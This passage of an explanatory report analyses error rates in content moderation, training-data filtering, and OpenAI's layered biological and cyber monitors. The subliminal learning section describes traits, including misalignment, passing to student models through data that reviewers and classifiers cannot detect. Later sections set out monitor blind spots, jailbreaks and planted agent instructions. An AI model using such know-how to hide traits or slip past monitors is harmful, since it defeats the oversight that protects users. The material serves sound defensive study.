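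By the end of March 2025, Meta reported, it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75% since the effort began. Over the first quarter the prevalence of most kinds of violating content stayed about the same. Prevalence is Meta's counterpart to the violative view rate, the estimated share of content views that are of violating content. There were two exceptions on Facebook:

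| | Before the change | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |

Meta calls both increases small, and in percentage points they are, but violent or graphic material rose by nearly 40% as a share of Facebook content views, from about 650 per million to about 900. Meta attributes the increase in bullying to a burst of sharing in March. It attributes the increase in violent content partly to more sharing and partly to its work on reducing mistakes, so by its own account, reducing false alarms let some more harmful content through.

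Whether this trade-off was a good one depends on how Meta counts its mistakes. Meta reports fewer of them, which a company can achieve simply by removing less. If 15 of every 100 removals are mistakes and the company then removes half as much with the same care, the number of mistakes halves, but each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. EMARKETER's figures for Facebook and Instagram show that removals for hateful conduct did fall, from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, while action on bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. The higher thresholds probably made each removal more reliable too, but the reported reduction in mistakes doesn't separate the two effects. The mistake figures also cover only the United States, while the prevalence figures cover all of Facebook, so a larger rise in prevalence among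 American users could be hard to see.

Meta had also changed some of its rules. Mark Zuckerberg had rolled back the company's hate speech policies earlier in the year, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. If the new rules allow a post that the old ones banned, views of it no longer count toward prevalence. Prevalence can therefore stay stable even if users see more of what Meta used to remove. YouTube saw the reverse effect when its violative view rate rose slightly after it tightened its rules on online gambling (YouTube, 2025).

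Relying more on user reports creates another problem, because users report many videos and posts that break no rule. In the second quarter of 2020, users flagged more than 15.5 million videos on YouTube, but YouTube removed only 382,499 videos that users had detected first. Software had already found some of the other flagged videos. A person or a further screen still has to sort through the reports.

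Meta has begun to use large language models for part of that sorting. Its first-quarter report said the models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas. It also said Meta was using them to remove posts from the review queue when they were very likely to be harmless, which gives reviewers more time for posts that are more likely to be harmful. But this adds another point at which a harmful post can be missed, after it has been flagged and before anyone has read it. Meta would have to audit the posts the models clear to find out how often that happens.

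The shift towards AI has continued. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, mentions tests of more advanced AI systems meant to make enforcement more accurate, but that alone doesn't show how much work has moved from people to software.

### How platforms estimate what they missed

Both companies estimate exposure to harm from random samples. For the violative view rate, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the share that break its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that the company uses sampling because it reveals violations its systems might be missing.

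Because the sample is drawn from views, a video with 10,000 views is 10,000 times as likely to be picked as a video with one. The rate therefore measures how much harmful material people watch, not how many harmful videos the screen missed. It also includes views of videos that YouTube later removed. A video that reaches thousands of people in its first few hours adds more to the rate than one that gets a hundred views over several weeks, which is sensible if the aim is to measure harm to viewers.

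Recall cannbe calculated from this rate, because it requires a count of the harm that the screen stopped, and a video blocked before anyone watches it has no views to count. In its article on the new measure, YouTube claims that automated flagging detects "94% of all violative content on YouTube". The company cannot know the total, because some violating content has never been found, so the 94% is almost certainly not recall but the share of removed videos that software found first. In the second quarter of 2020, that share was about 95%, or 10.8 million of 11.4 million. A platform whose screen missed half of all harmful videos could report the same percentage if users and staff found few of the missed ones.

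YouTube publishes narrow ranges for the violative view rate. If 0.16–0.18% is a 95% interval, a simple random sample would need roughly 650,000 labelled views to produce it, though rounding makes that estimate quite uncertain. YouTube may label that many, or it may use a more efficient sampling design.

Even a very large sample doesn't remove labelling errors. If reviewers wrongly marked one in every thousand harmless videos as a violation, that would add 0.1 percentage points to the rate, more than the entire 0.08–0.09% that Google reports for the last quarter of 2024. YouTube's reviewers must therefore make this error less often, but even a few such errors would account for much of the reported rate. Reviewers can also miss real violations, which the rate then leaves out.

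The NZ Herald raised a related objection when YouTube introduced the measure. YouTube decides for itself which videos break its rules, so the rate may fall if it judges fewer of them to be violations. Nobody outside the company audited the figures, although YouTube did not rule out a future audit. Changes in method can also affect the rate, which dropped from 0.19–0.21% in the second quarter of 2021 to 0.09–0.11% in the third. Google notes that it keeps improving the method and that each figure reflects the one in use at the time, so part of the drop could reflect a change in measurement.

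### Auditing a million items

An audit of individual items, rather than views, can estimate recall. In the earlier example of a million items, the screen caught 850 harmful items and missed 150, which were among the 989,160 items it passed. A random sample of 10,000 passed items would contain 1.5 of those 150 on average. The sample covers about one passed item in 99, so the auditor multiplies the number of harmful items found by 99 to estimate how many the screen missed.

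| Misses found in the audit | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in the whole pile | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 99 | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 198 | 81% |
| 3 | 13% | 297 | 74% |
| 4 or more | 7% | 396 or more | 68% or less |

The true recall is 85%, but no audit of this size can produce that figure. An auditor who finds no harmful items can still set an upper limit on how many were missed. If a share q of the passed items is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random draws is about e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq is 3. Finding none in 10,000 draws is therefore good evidence that q is below 0.03%, which means fewer than about 297 misses among the passed items. Recall could still be as low as 74%.

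The auditor would need to read about 100,000 items, and find around 15 misses, to estimate the total number of misses to within about half of its true value. A small audit can still expose a very bad screen. The screen with 17% recall in the earlier comparison passed 4,150 harmful items, and an audit of 10,000 passed items would find about 42 of them.

Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling some groups of passed items more heavily. Harmful items are usually more common just below the cut-off, where the screen nearly flagged them. Suppose 19,160 passed items scored in that range and contain 120 of the 150 misses, while the other 970,000 contain 30. The auditor reads 5,000 items from each group.

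| | Items | Misses | Misses found on average | Each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 19,160 | 120 | 31 | 3.8 items |
| All other passed items | 970,000 | 30 | 0.15 | 194 items |

The weights in the last column correct for the uneven sampling, so the estimate is still right on average. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, drops from about 122 misses to about 78. The audit also finds about 31 harmful items, compared with one or two in a plain random audit. Engineers can use these items to improve the screen.

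Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring items. In about 86% of such audits, the auditor would find no misses among these items and would estimate the total at about 120 instead of 150.

Oversampling near the cut-off does worse when most misses score far below it. Suppose the numbers are reversed, with only 30 misses near the cut-off and 120 far below it, perhaps because of a new code word. More than half of the audits would then find no low-scoring misses. Those audits would estimate about 30 misses in total and recall of about 97%, when the true figures are 150 and 85%. The standard error would be about 153, larger than for a plain random audit of the same size. Oversampling therefore helps to the extent that the score predicts where the misses are, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

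Labelling errors also distort the estimate. If the auditor wrongly labels one harmless item in a thousand as harmful, a plain audit of 10,000 produces about ten false finds on top of the 1.5 real ones, and the estimate comes out near 1,140 misses. Having a second reader check every apparent find would remove most of the false ones with little extra work, because there are so few to check. Harmful items that the auditor wrongly passes are harder to recover, because someone would have to read the whole sample again.

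### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates both human review and the reporting of errors. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, and Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide those complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, not by automated means alone. This rule applies only to complaints, so a platform may still remove a post automatically, as YouTube did in 2020, as long as people are involved in deciding any complaint about the removal.

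This mainly protects people from false alarms. But Article 20 also gives someone who reported a post the right to complain if the platform decides to leave it up. That covers misses that a user reported, but not harmful items that pass the screen and that nobody reports.

Article 15 requires platforms to publish transparency reports showing how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. Under Article 15(1)(e), the reports must also describe any automated moderation tools, with indicators of their accuracy, their possible rate of error and any safeguards. For the largest platforms, Article 42 requires reports every six months, with the accuracy indicators broken down by language and figures for moderation staff. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company would switch from quarterly to half-yearly reports from 2026 to match the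 timetable of the European reports.

The reporting rule could in principle cover false alarms and misses alike, but Article 15 does not define the rate of error. The screen in the million-item example has several:

| Possible "rate of error" | Value |
|---|---|
| Flagged items that are harmless | 92% |
| Harmful items that the screen passes | 15% |
| All items that the screen sorts wrongly | 1.0% |
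| Passed items that are harmful | 0.015% |

A company could choose any of these and describe it accurately. It could also use the share of removals that it reversed on appeal. That share is easy to calculate because the complaints system already produces the numbers, but it does not count misses. To report the 15%, the company would need people to label a random sample of what the screen passed, which neither Article 15 nor Article 20 requires.

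## Training data: keyword lists, classifiers and traits that neither can see

AI developers also screen the text and images they use to train their models. A language model can learn dangerous facts from its training data, and removing them afterwards is difficult. The risk is greatest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could undo earlier safeguards on such models. If developers remove documents containing such facts before training, the model has much less dangerous knowledge to recover.

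The main training set in that study contained about 410 million documents. Reading them at a minute each would take about 3,400 people a year of full-time work. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used software for both stages of their screening, with the second stage as the fallback for the first.

### A keyword list backed by a classifier

The researchers wanted a model that lacked "proxy" knowledge, biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. They started from papers on such subjects in WMDP, a public collection that also includes test questions. A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were just as common in general biology, which left 6,178.

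Software then searched every training document for these terms. Documents containing fewer than two stayed in the training set without further checks. The rest went to a classifier that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier scored each document in chunks, and the researchers removed the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105.

They chose this very low cut-off because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. Losing one harmless web page does a developer almost no harm. The expense of having a person check the page would usually outweigh the harm of deleting it by mistake, so under Chow's rule it makes sense that the pipeline had no human reviewers.

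The models were trained first on general web text and then on a smaller final set with more scientific material. The keyword list escalated 8.42% of documents in the general set and 9.36% in the final set, about 43 million in all. In the final set, the classifier confirmed a little over half of the escalated documents, so the two stages together removed 4.96% of the set. With a cut-off of 0.5, they removed only 2.02%. The researchers also tested a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had escalated.

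### What the keyword list misses

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on labelled papers they had set aside and on versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The list had 98.02% recall and 58.28% precision. The researchers did not publish equivalent error rates for the classifier.

They then added web pages that a language model had labelled. Precision fell to 44.02% and recall rose slightly, to 98.21%. The higher recall adds no evidence about how much the list misses on ordinary web pages, because the researchers drew the added pages from those the list had already escalated. The list was bound to catch all 1,027 harmful pages among them. Adding these catches to about 9,800 documents with a recall of 98.02% gives 98.21%. The cancer scan example had the same problem, because doctors rarely checked the patients whose scans looked normal.

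A document with no listed terms never reaches the classifier, even though the classifier might well recognise it. Such a document might describe a dangerous procedure in everyday words or another language, or cover a subject that was missing from the original papers. A better classifier would remove fewer harmless documents but recover none of these misses, so the two stages together can never have higher recall than the list alone.

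The researchers did not measure error rates on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they read a small random sample of what the two-stage filter removed. The sample included false alarms such as a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. To find misses, they would have had to read a sample of the documents the filter kept.

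### Testing the models instead of the filter

The main evidence that the filter worked comes from tests of the finished models. One test used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the researchers checked which answer the model rated most likely, without showing it the options side by side. Guessing would score about 25% on either test. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

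| Filtering | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List first, both stages in final set | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance when the options were hidden, but the models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice. The general scores barely changed. Most of the apparent improvement in the last two rows comes from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering makes a model better.

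The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, which filtering cannot prevent.

O'Brien and colleagues infer from the low scores that their filters must have caught enough of the proxy documents. This is reasonable for the subjects in the test, but the papers they used to build the list came from a collection that includes the sources of the test questions. If that collection left out a dangerous subject, the list would probably miss documents about it, and the test would have no questions to show what the model had learned from them.

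### The LAION-5B audit

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the public web, which developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, filtered the links mainly by how well each image matched its caption, which is unrelated to whether the image is legal. It used separate classifiers to detect sexual and offensive content. When it released the dataset, LAION warned that harmful images might remain even in its "safe mode".

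In December 2023, Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the LAION-5B dataset included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Gizmodo, the observatory's researchers used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool for identifying such images. They identified 1,008 links. They had checked only part of the dataset, so the true number was probably higher (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023).

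The 1,008 links are about one in every 5.8 million, far too few for a random audit of any practical size to find. Matching images against lists of known material works at this scale because people have already identified the images on those lists. This matching shares the main weakness of a keyword list, since it cannot find an abusive image that nobody has reported.

LAION withdrew the dataset immediately, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory also asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a new version that it had checked against lists from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada.

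The Decoder reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008. LAION called this an upper limit because many of the links had probably stopped working. But the number is an upper limit only for known material, since the same check would have passed any image that wasn't on the lists. Cleaning the dataset also didn't change models already trained on it.

### Subliminal learning

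A biologist could recognise a dangerous paper that the keyword list had missed, and a trained analyst could recognise an abusive image. The difficulty in both cases is getting the item to the right person. But with subliminal learning, a reviewer could read every item and still find nothing wrong.

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in July 2025. One language model, the teacher, has a trait such as a love of owls, and a second model, the student, picks it up from training data that has nothing to do with owls. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

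1. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, which made it the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. They removed any answer that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a copy of the original model, the student, on those lists without giving it the instruction.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a control student, which had learned from numbers written by a model with no instruction.

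For several animals, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than the control did. The effect was sometimes much larger with politicians. In one case, a control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Cloud and colleagues had also transferred misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour. They had found the effect in computer code and written reasoning as well as in numbers.

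van der Weijden and colleagues then looked for the trait in the data. Some numbers, such as 123 and 678, came up unusually often, but they were just as common in the control data. A simple classifier trained to tell the teacher's sequences from the control sequences had an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. A human reviewer would be unlikely to do better, because a list such as "412, 533, 654" contains nothing to recognise.

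The effect can also occur in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), by Gisler, He and Qiu, the teacher paraphrased texts, and two automated judges and a keyword filter checked the results. Two of five animal preferences still transferred strongly, two transferred weakly, and one showed no significant effect. No human reviewers checked the paraphrases, so some may have contained subtle hints that a careful reader would have noticed.

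Skills can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment with a teacher that had learned to count letters in lists of words. A student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

### Why the two models must share a starting point

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student trained to imitate those numbers develops a similar shift, so it also favours cats when asked about animals. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the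 student disappeared.

The shift affects each model's numbers differently. Steering a second model, OLMo, towards a set of traits made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits. Training OLMo to imitate Qwen's numbers would therefore do little to produce the shift.

A dataset can therefore change one model and leave another unchanged. A reviewer could not correctly label a single list of numbers harmful or harmless, because the harm depends on the other lists and on which model learns from them. Recall also has no clear meaning here, because it relies on counting harmful items, and even a perfect audit of the individual lists would find no misses.

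### How fragile the effect is

Several studies from 2026 found that subliminal learning is easy to disrupt. Ministral, one of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested, was almost unaffected. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA takes less compute than full training because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Transfer was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full training in any of the three models they tried.

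These results come from small open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose the details of that training, so it is unclear whether the limits apply to those models.

The effect also depends on the wording around the question. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, it named them in only 12.9%, against a baseline of 8.9%. A tester who left the prompt out could easily have concluded that almost nothing had transferred.

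### Checking the dataset as a whole

A signal too weak to detect in one item may be clear across thousands. If the AUROC of 0.53 reflects a real difference, the classifier's average scores for the two kinds of sequence are about a tenth of a standard deviation apart, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. That gap is almost useless for judging one sequence. But the average score of 10,000 independent sequences has a standard error of only a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the same gap would be obvious. However, van der Weijden and colleagues trained their classifier on examples with and without the trait, which a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for would not have.

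*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from the dataset. It worked even on datasets that barely changed the students trained on them, including two Llama-3 students. Recovering an instruction therefore doesn't show that the trait will transfer, and a developer who discarded every dataset that yielded an instruction would lose some harmless ones. But a reviewer can read a recovered instruction and judge whether it is worrying, which they can't do with the number lists.

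## OpenAI's layered monitors for biological and cyber requests

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information someone supplies in a prompt, so AI companies also screen users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI introduced one such system in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI has published error rates for separate stages of this system.

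The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's launch safety document, says that OpenAI used the system because it had decided to treat the product as "High" in biological capability. This meant that the product might help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could, and described the decision as a precaution.

### From a topic check to a banned account

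OpenAI first trained the agent itself to refuse all help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed practical advice on dual-use topics, which are areas of legitimate biology that could also help an attacker. Software then checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer, in two steps:

1. A fast topic classifier decides whether the content is about biology. Content on any other subject goes no further.
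2. A slower reasoning model, the monitor, decides whether a response belongs to one of the categories in OpenAI's list of biological threats, and so whether the user may see it.

The list separates help with weapons, high-risk dual-use help and low-risk general explanations. Much of the difficulty is in telling the last two apart, since the same laboratory advice could help someone develop a vaccine or a pathogen.

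No person takes part in either step. Afterwards, OpenAI uses automated systems and reviewers with expertise in biological threats to find and ban users who are trying to make a weapon, and in extreme cases it may also notify the police. A reviewer therefore decides whether someone keeps an account, not whether a particular answer goes out. This fits OpenAI's expectation that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model over weeks or months.

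### What OpenAI measured

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from other subjects | Separate risky biology from other biology |
| Test set | Content resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | Deliberately difficult cases, labelled by biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. That figure is recall for biology in general, and recall for harmful biology could be quite different. Out of 1,000 biology conversations, the classifier would miss about 40. If ten of the 1,000 were harmful, all ten could be among those 40, or none. Dangerous requests may be easier to detect than average because they use technical terms, or harder because the user is being vague. The synthetic labels presumably came from another model. If so,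 content that both models failed to classify as biology would not count as a miss.

The monitor's test was much harder because OpenAI built it partly from harmful cases that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and partly from borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Recall on ordinary harmful requests may well be higher than 84%, although it could be lower on a kind of request that nobody thought to include in the test.

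The monitor's precision is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test cases were violations. The published figures imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the acceptable cases if half the test cases were violations, but about 11% if a fifth were. OpenAI gives neither this share nor the size of either test set, though it says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous interactions. It also lists "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages without defining the term, which probably refers to how often the software runs properly rather than how often its classifications are correct.

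### Screens in series

The monitor examines only what the topic classifier has selected, so the two work in series. A harmful item has to be flagged at every stage to be caught at the end. If r₁ is the share of harmful items that the first stage flags, r₂ the share of those that the second stage flags, and r₃ the share of the remainder that a reviewer confirms, then

overall recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃.

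With 95% for the topic classifier, 84% for the monitor and an invented 90% for the reviewer, 1,000 harmful items would go through as follows:

| Stage | Harmful items received | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Monitor | 950 | 798 | 152 |
| Reviewer | 798 | 718 | 80 |

The three stages together catch about 72% of harmful items, less than the weakest stage does alone. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 80%, because 202 harmful items never reach the reviewer. Improving the monitor from 84% to 95%, with the reviewer unchanged, would raise the total to 81%. No later stage can recover the 50 items that the first one missed. The same limit applies to O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list and to the two-stage filter in Anthropic's Claude Code.

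Designers accept this loss because the stages' false-alarm rates multiply too. If the first stage selects 10% of harmless items and the second flags 5% of those, the system flags only 0.5% of harmless items. The slow, expensive model also processes far fewer items.

The 72% is an illustration, not an estimate for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI measured the two stages on different tasks and test sets. The formula also requires the monitor's recall on items that the topic classifier has already flagged. Suppose instead that the topic classifier had 95% recall and the monitor had 84% on the same set of harmful items. Together they would catch 79% of the items if they never missed the same one, and up to 84% if the monitor would also have missed everything the topic classifier passed.

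Reviewing accounts helps catch persistent users, because each harmful request gives the system another chance to flag them. Suppose the automated stages have an 80% chance of catching each harmful request. If someone makes ten such requests, the chance that all of them are blocked is only about 10%, so the user will probably get some help. But the system has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of the first three, which may be enough to send the account to a reviewer.

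This assumes that each miss is independent of the last, which is optimistic. If the screen misses someone's first request because its training examples don't cover the subject, it will probably miss the next one too. In the worst case, 20% of these users would never be flagged, however many requests they made. OpenAI has concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many different requests and so would cause repeated misses.

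OpenAI tested the account stage on two days of traffic from red-teamers, people it had asked to look for weaknesses. Every active red-teamer reached the high-risk review queue, and staff banned them all. This was probably an easy test, because red-teamers ask for prohibited help repeatedly. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were involved. If there were 16, the number of experts in one of its campaigns, catching all of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 17%. The test also doesn't show what share of attackers reviewers would catch in ordinary traffic, where they would have to distinguish attackers from biologists.

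### Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks after ChatGPT agent's, reports that OpenAI put the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same High category and activated its safeguards. OpenAI made a larger change with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, when it added activation classifiers. These look for patterns in activations, the numbers a language model computes as it produces each piece of text, whereas ordinary classifiers read the text itself.

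In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI claims that the cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. This figure doesn't measure recall, because a screen can block more either by catching more harm or by applying a broader definition of potential harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the new measures cause friction for harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

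OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how these classifiers fit into the current design, which covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. In higher-risk uses, one set monitors the model's activations as it writes an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or resumes sending it. This partly addresses a weakness OpenAI had acknowledged in ChatGPT agent, where users could sometimes glimpse prohibited information in the agent's working before the system blocked the final answer.

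Activation classifiers also help with the topic check that all conversations go through. They run in parallel with an updated version of the older topic classifiers, and a flag from any one classifier sends the content to the monitor, now called the safety reasoner. A harmful item therefore gets past the topic check only if every classifier misses it.

The figures below are invented to show the effect of combining two classifiers. The first reads text and the second reads activations.

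| Arrangement | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier alone | 95% | 10% |
| Activation classifier alone | 90% | 10% |
| Both must flag | 85.5% | 1% |
| Either can flag, errors unrelated | 99.5% | 19% |
| Either can flag, errors overlap completely | 95% | 10% |

When the errors are unrelated, the chance that both classifiers miss a harmful item is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. False alarms nearly double, because a harmless item now has two chances of being flagged. When the errors overlap completely, the second classifier catches no additional harmful items. A developer can test for overlap by running the second classifier on harmful items the first one missed. Out of 50 such items, it would catch 45 if the errors were unrelated and none if they overlapped completely.

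If the topic check catches 99.5%, the best result at this stage, and the monitor still catches 84% of what it receives, overall recall rises only from 80% to about 84%. The monitor would then account for most of the remaining misses.

Classifiers that read text may plausibly make different mistakes from those that read activations, because they use different evidence. They could still share blind spots if OpenAI trained them on similar examples. To reduce overlapping errors, OpenAI kept Astra's training to refuse harmful biological requests separate from the classifiers' training, which it said would "decorrelate" the safeguards. Either a refusal or a monitor can stop a harmful answer, so their independence matters as much as the recall of either one.

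*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies screens that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out, and it provides a little evidence on combining similar screens. Averaging three language models' risk scores gave an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single model. We would expect such a small gain if the models shared many of their mistakes, but Ray did not test whether the gain could be due to chance.

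For Astra, OpenAI tested the safety reasoner both alone and together with the topic check. The combined test is more useful than multiplying two recalls from different sources, because it includes any overlap between the two stages' errors. The examples were borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic cases of behaviour not seen in real use. The result therefore doesn't measure the share of harmful requests caught in ordinary traffic.

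Human reviewers still assess accounts, but they now do so later in the process. An account that reaches a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review, and only "in certain cases" to a person. Instead of banning the account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, make the model refuse a wider range of requests, or restrict access to its biological or cyber capabilities. Vetted researchers can apply for looser limits. Treating accounts differently makes sense because the same question about a virus is more likely to be harmful coming from an account with a record of suspicious requests than from a vetted laboratory.

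### Recall depends on the kind of harm

A screen's recall is often quoted as if it were a fixed property of the model, but it can vary a great deal between kinds of violation. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on two sets of examples:

| Test set | Violations flagged | Acceptable items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions written for the study | 85% | 9% |
| Instructions from AgentDojo | 54% | 10% |

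The first set had 60 actions, some acceptable and some that broke rules, such as those on privacy and payments. AgentDojo is a public test of whether agents follow instructions that an outsider has planted in an email or web page. Ray used 35 of these planted instructions as examples of violations and 97 ordinary user requests as examples of acceptable behavior.

The false-alarm rates are nearly the same, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the gap. The 54% is based on only 35 violations, which gives it a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 70%. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Ray attributes it to the fact that Llama Guard screens for harmful content, and its categories cover only part of what an agent might do wrong. For example, an instruction to send money to a particular account may contain nothing violent or hateful.

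Whether an instruction is a violation may depend entirely on who gave it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of agent actions. The action and instruction were worded identically within each pair, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted source in the other. A model with three billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in only 15 pairs and gave both the same score in the other 108. A model with seven billion parameters got 116 pairs right. Yet the smaller model had done well on the 60 hand-written actions, with an AUROC of 0.92. A company that tested it only on those would have had little warning that it judged authority so poorly.

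The Astra results show a similar gap between two ways of defining a harmful biological request. In OpenAI's tests, the model without the monitors responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two organisations used different prompts and different standards for what counts as harmful, and SecureBio warned in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model does give can vary in how risky they are. The 17.1% of requests that weren't refused therefore didn't necessarily produce dangerous help. But a reader couldn't have predicted from either of OpenAI's percentages how the system would perform by SecureBio's standard.

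SecureBio's results also show that, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of requests that got through when they should have been refused fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. One would expect this pattern from adding screens in parallel, but a stricter threshold or a more cautious model would also produce it.

### Outside tests and criticism

Several outside groups have searched for requests that the safeguards miss. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that each let an attacker past some of the defences but not all. OpenAI's summary says that the system relies heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. The UK AI Security Institute found seven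 universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI says it fixed them all.

Like Anthropic's targeted audits with Clio, these searches can uncover new kinds of misses but can't establish a miss rate. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that no weakness exists. Four private firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, and it found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations.

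OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the testing in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* so that the outside testers could see what the model was capable of. High scores in that report therefore show how much the filters have to stop, but not how often they succeed.

The blogger thezvi complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card for that model omits a lot of what Anthropic publishes in its own cards. OpenAI's general explanation, given in both the ChatGPT agent and Astra cards, is that the cards summarise an internal report containing details that might help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold test prompts and the exact wording of policies, but a much less convincing one for leaving out the number of cases behind the 84% or the share of them that were violations. Without those figures, an outsider can't work out the margin of error or the false-alarm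 rate.

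## Violent threats in ChatGPT: the Tumbler Ridge account

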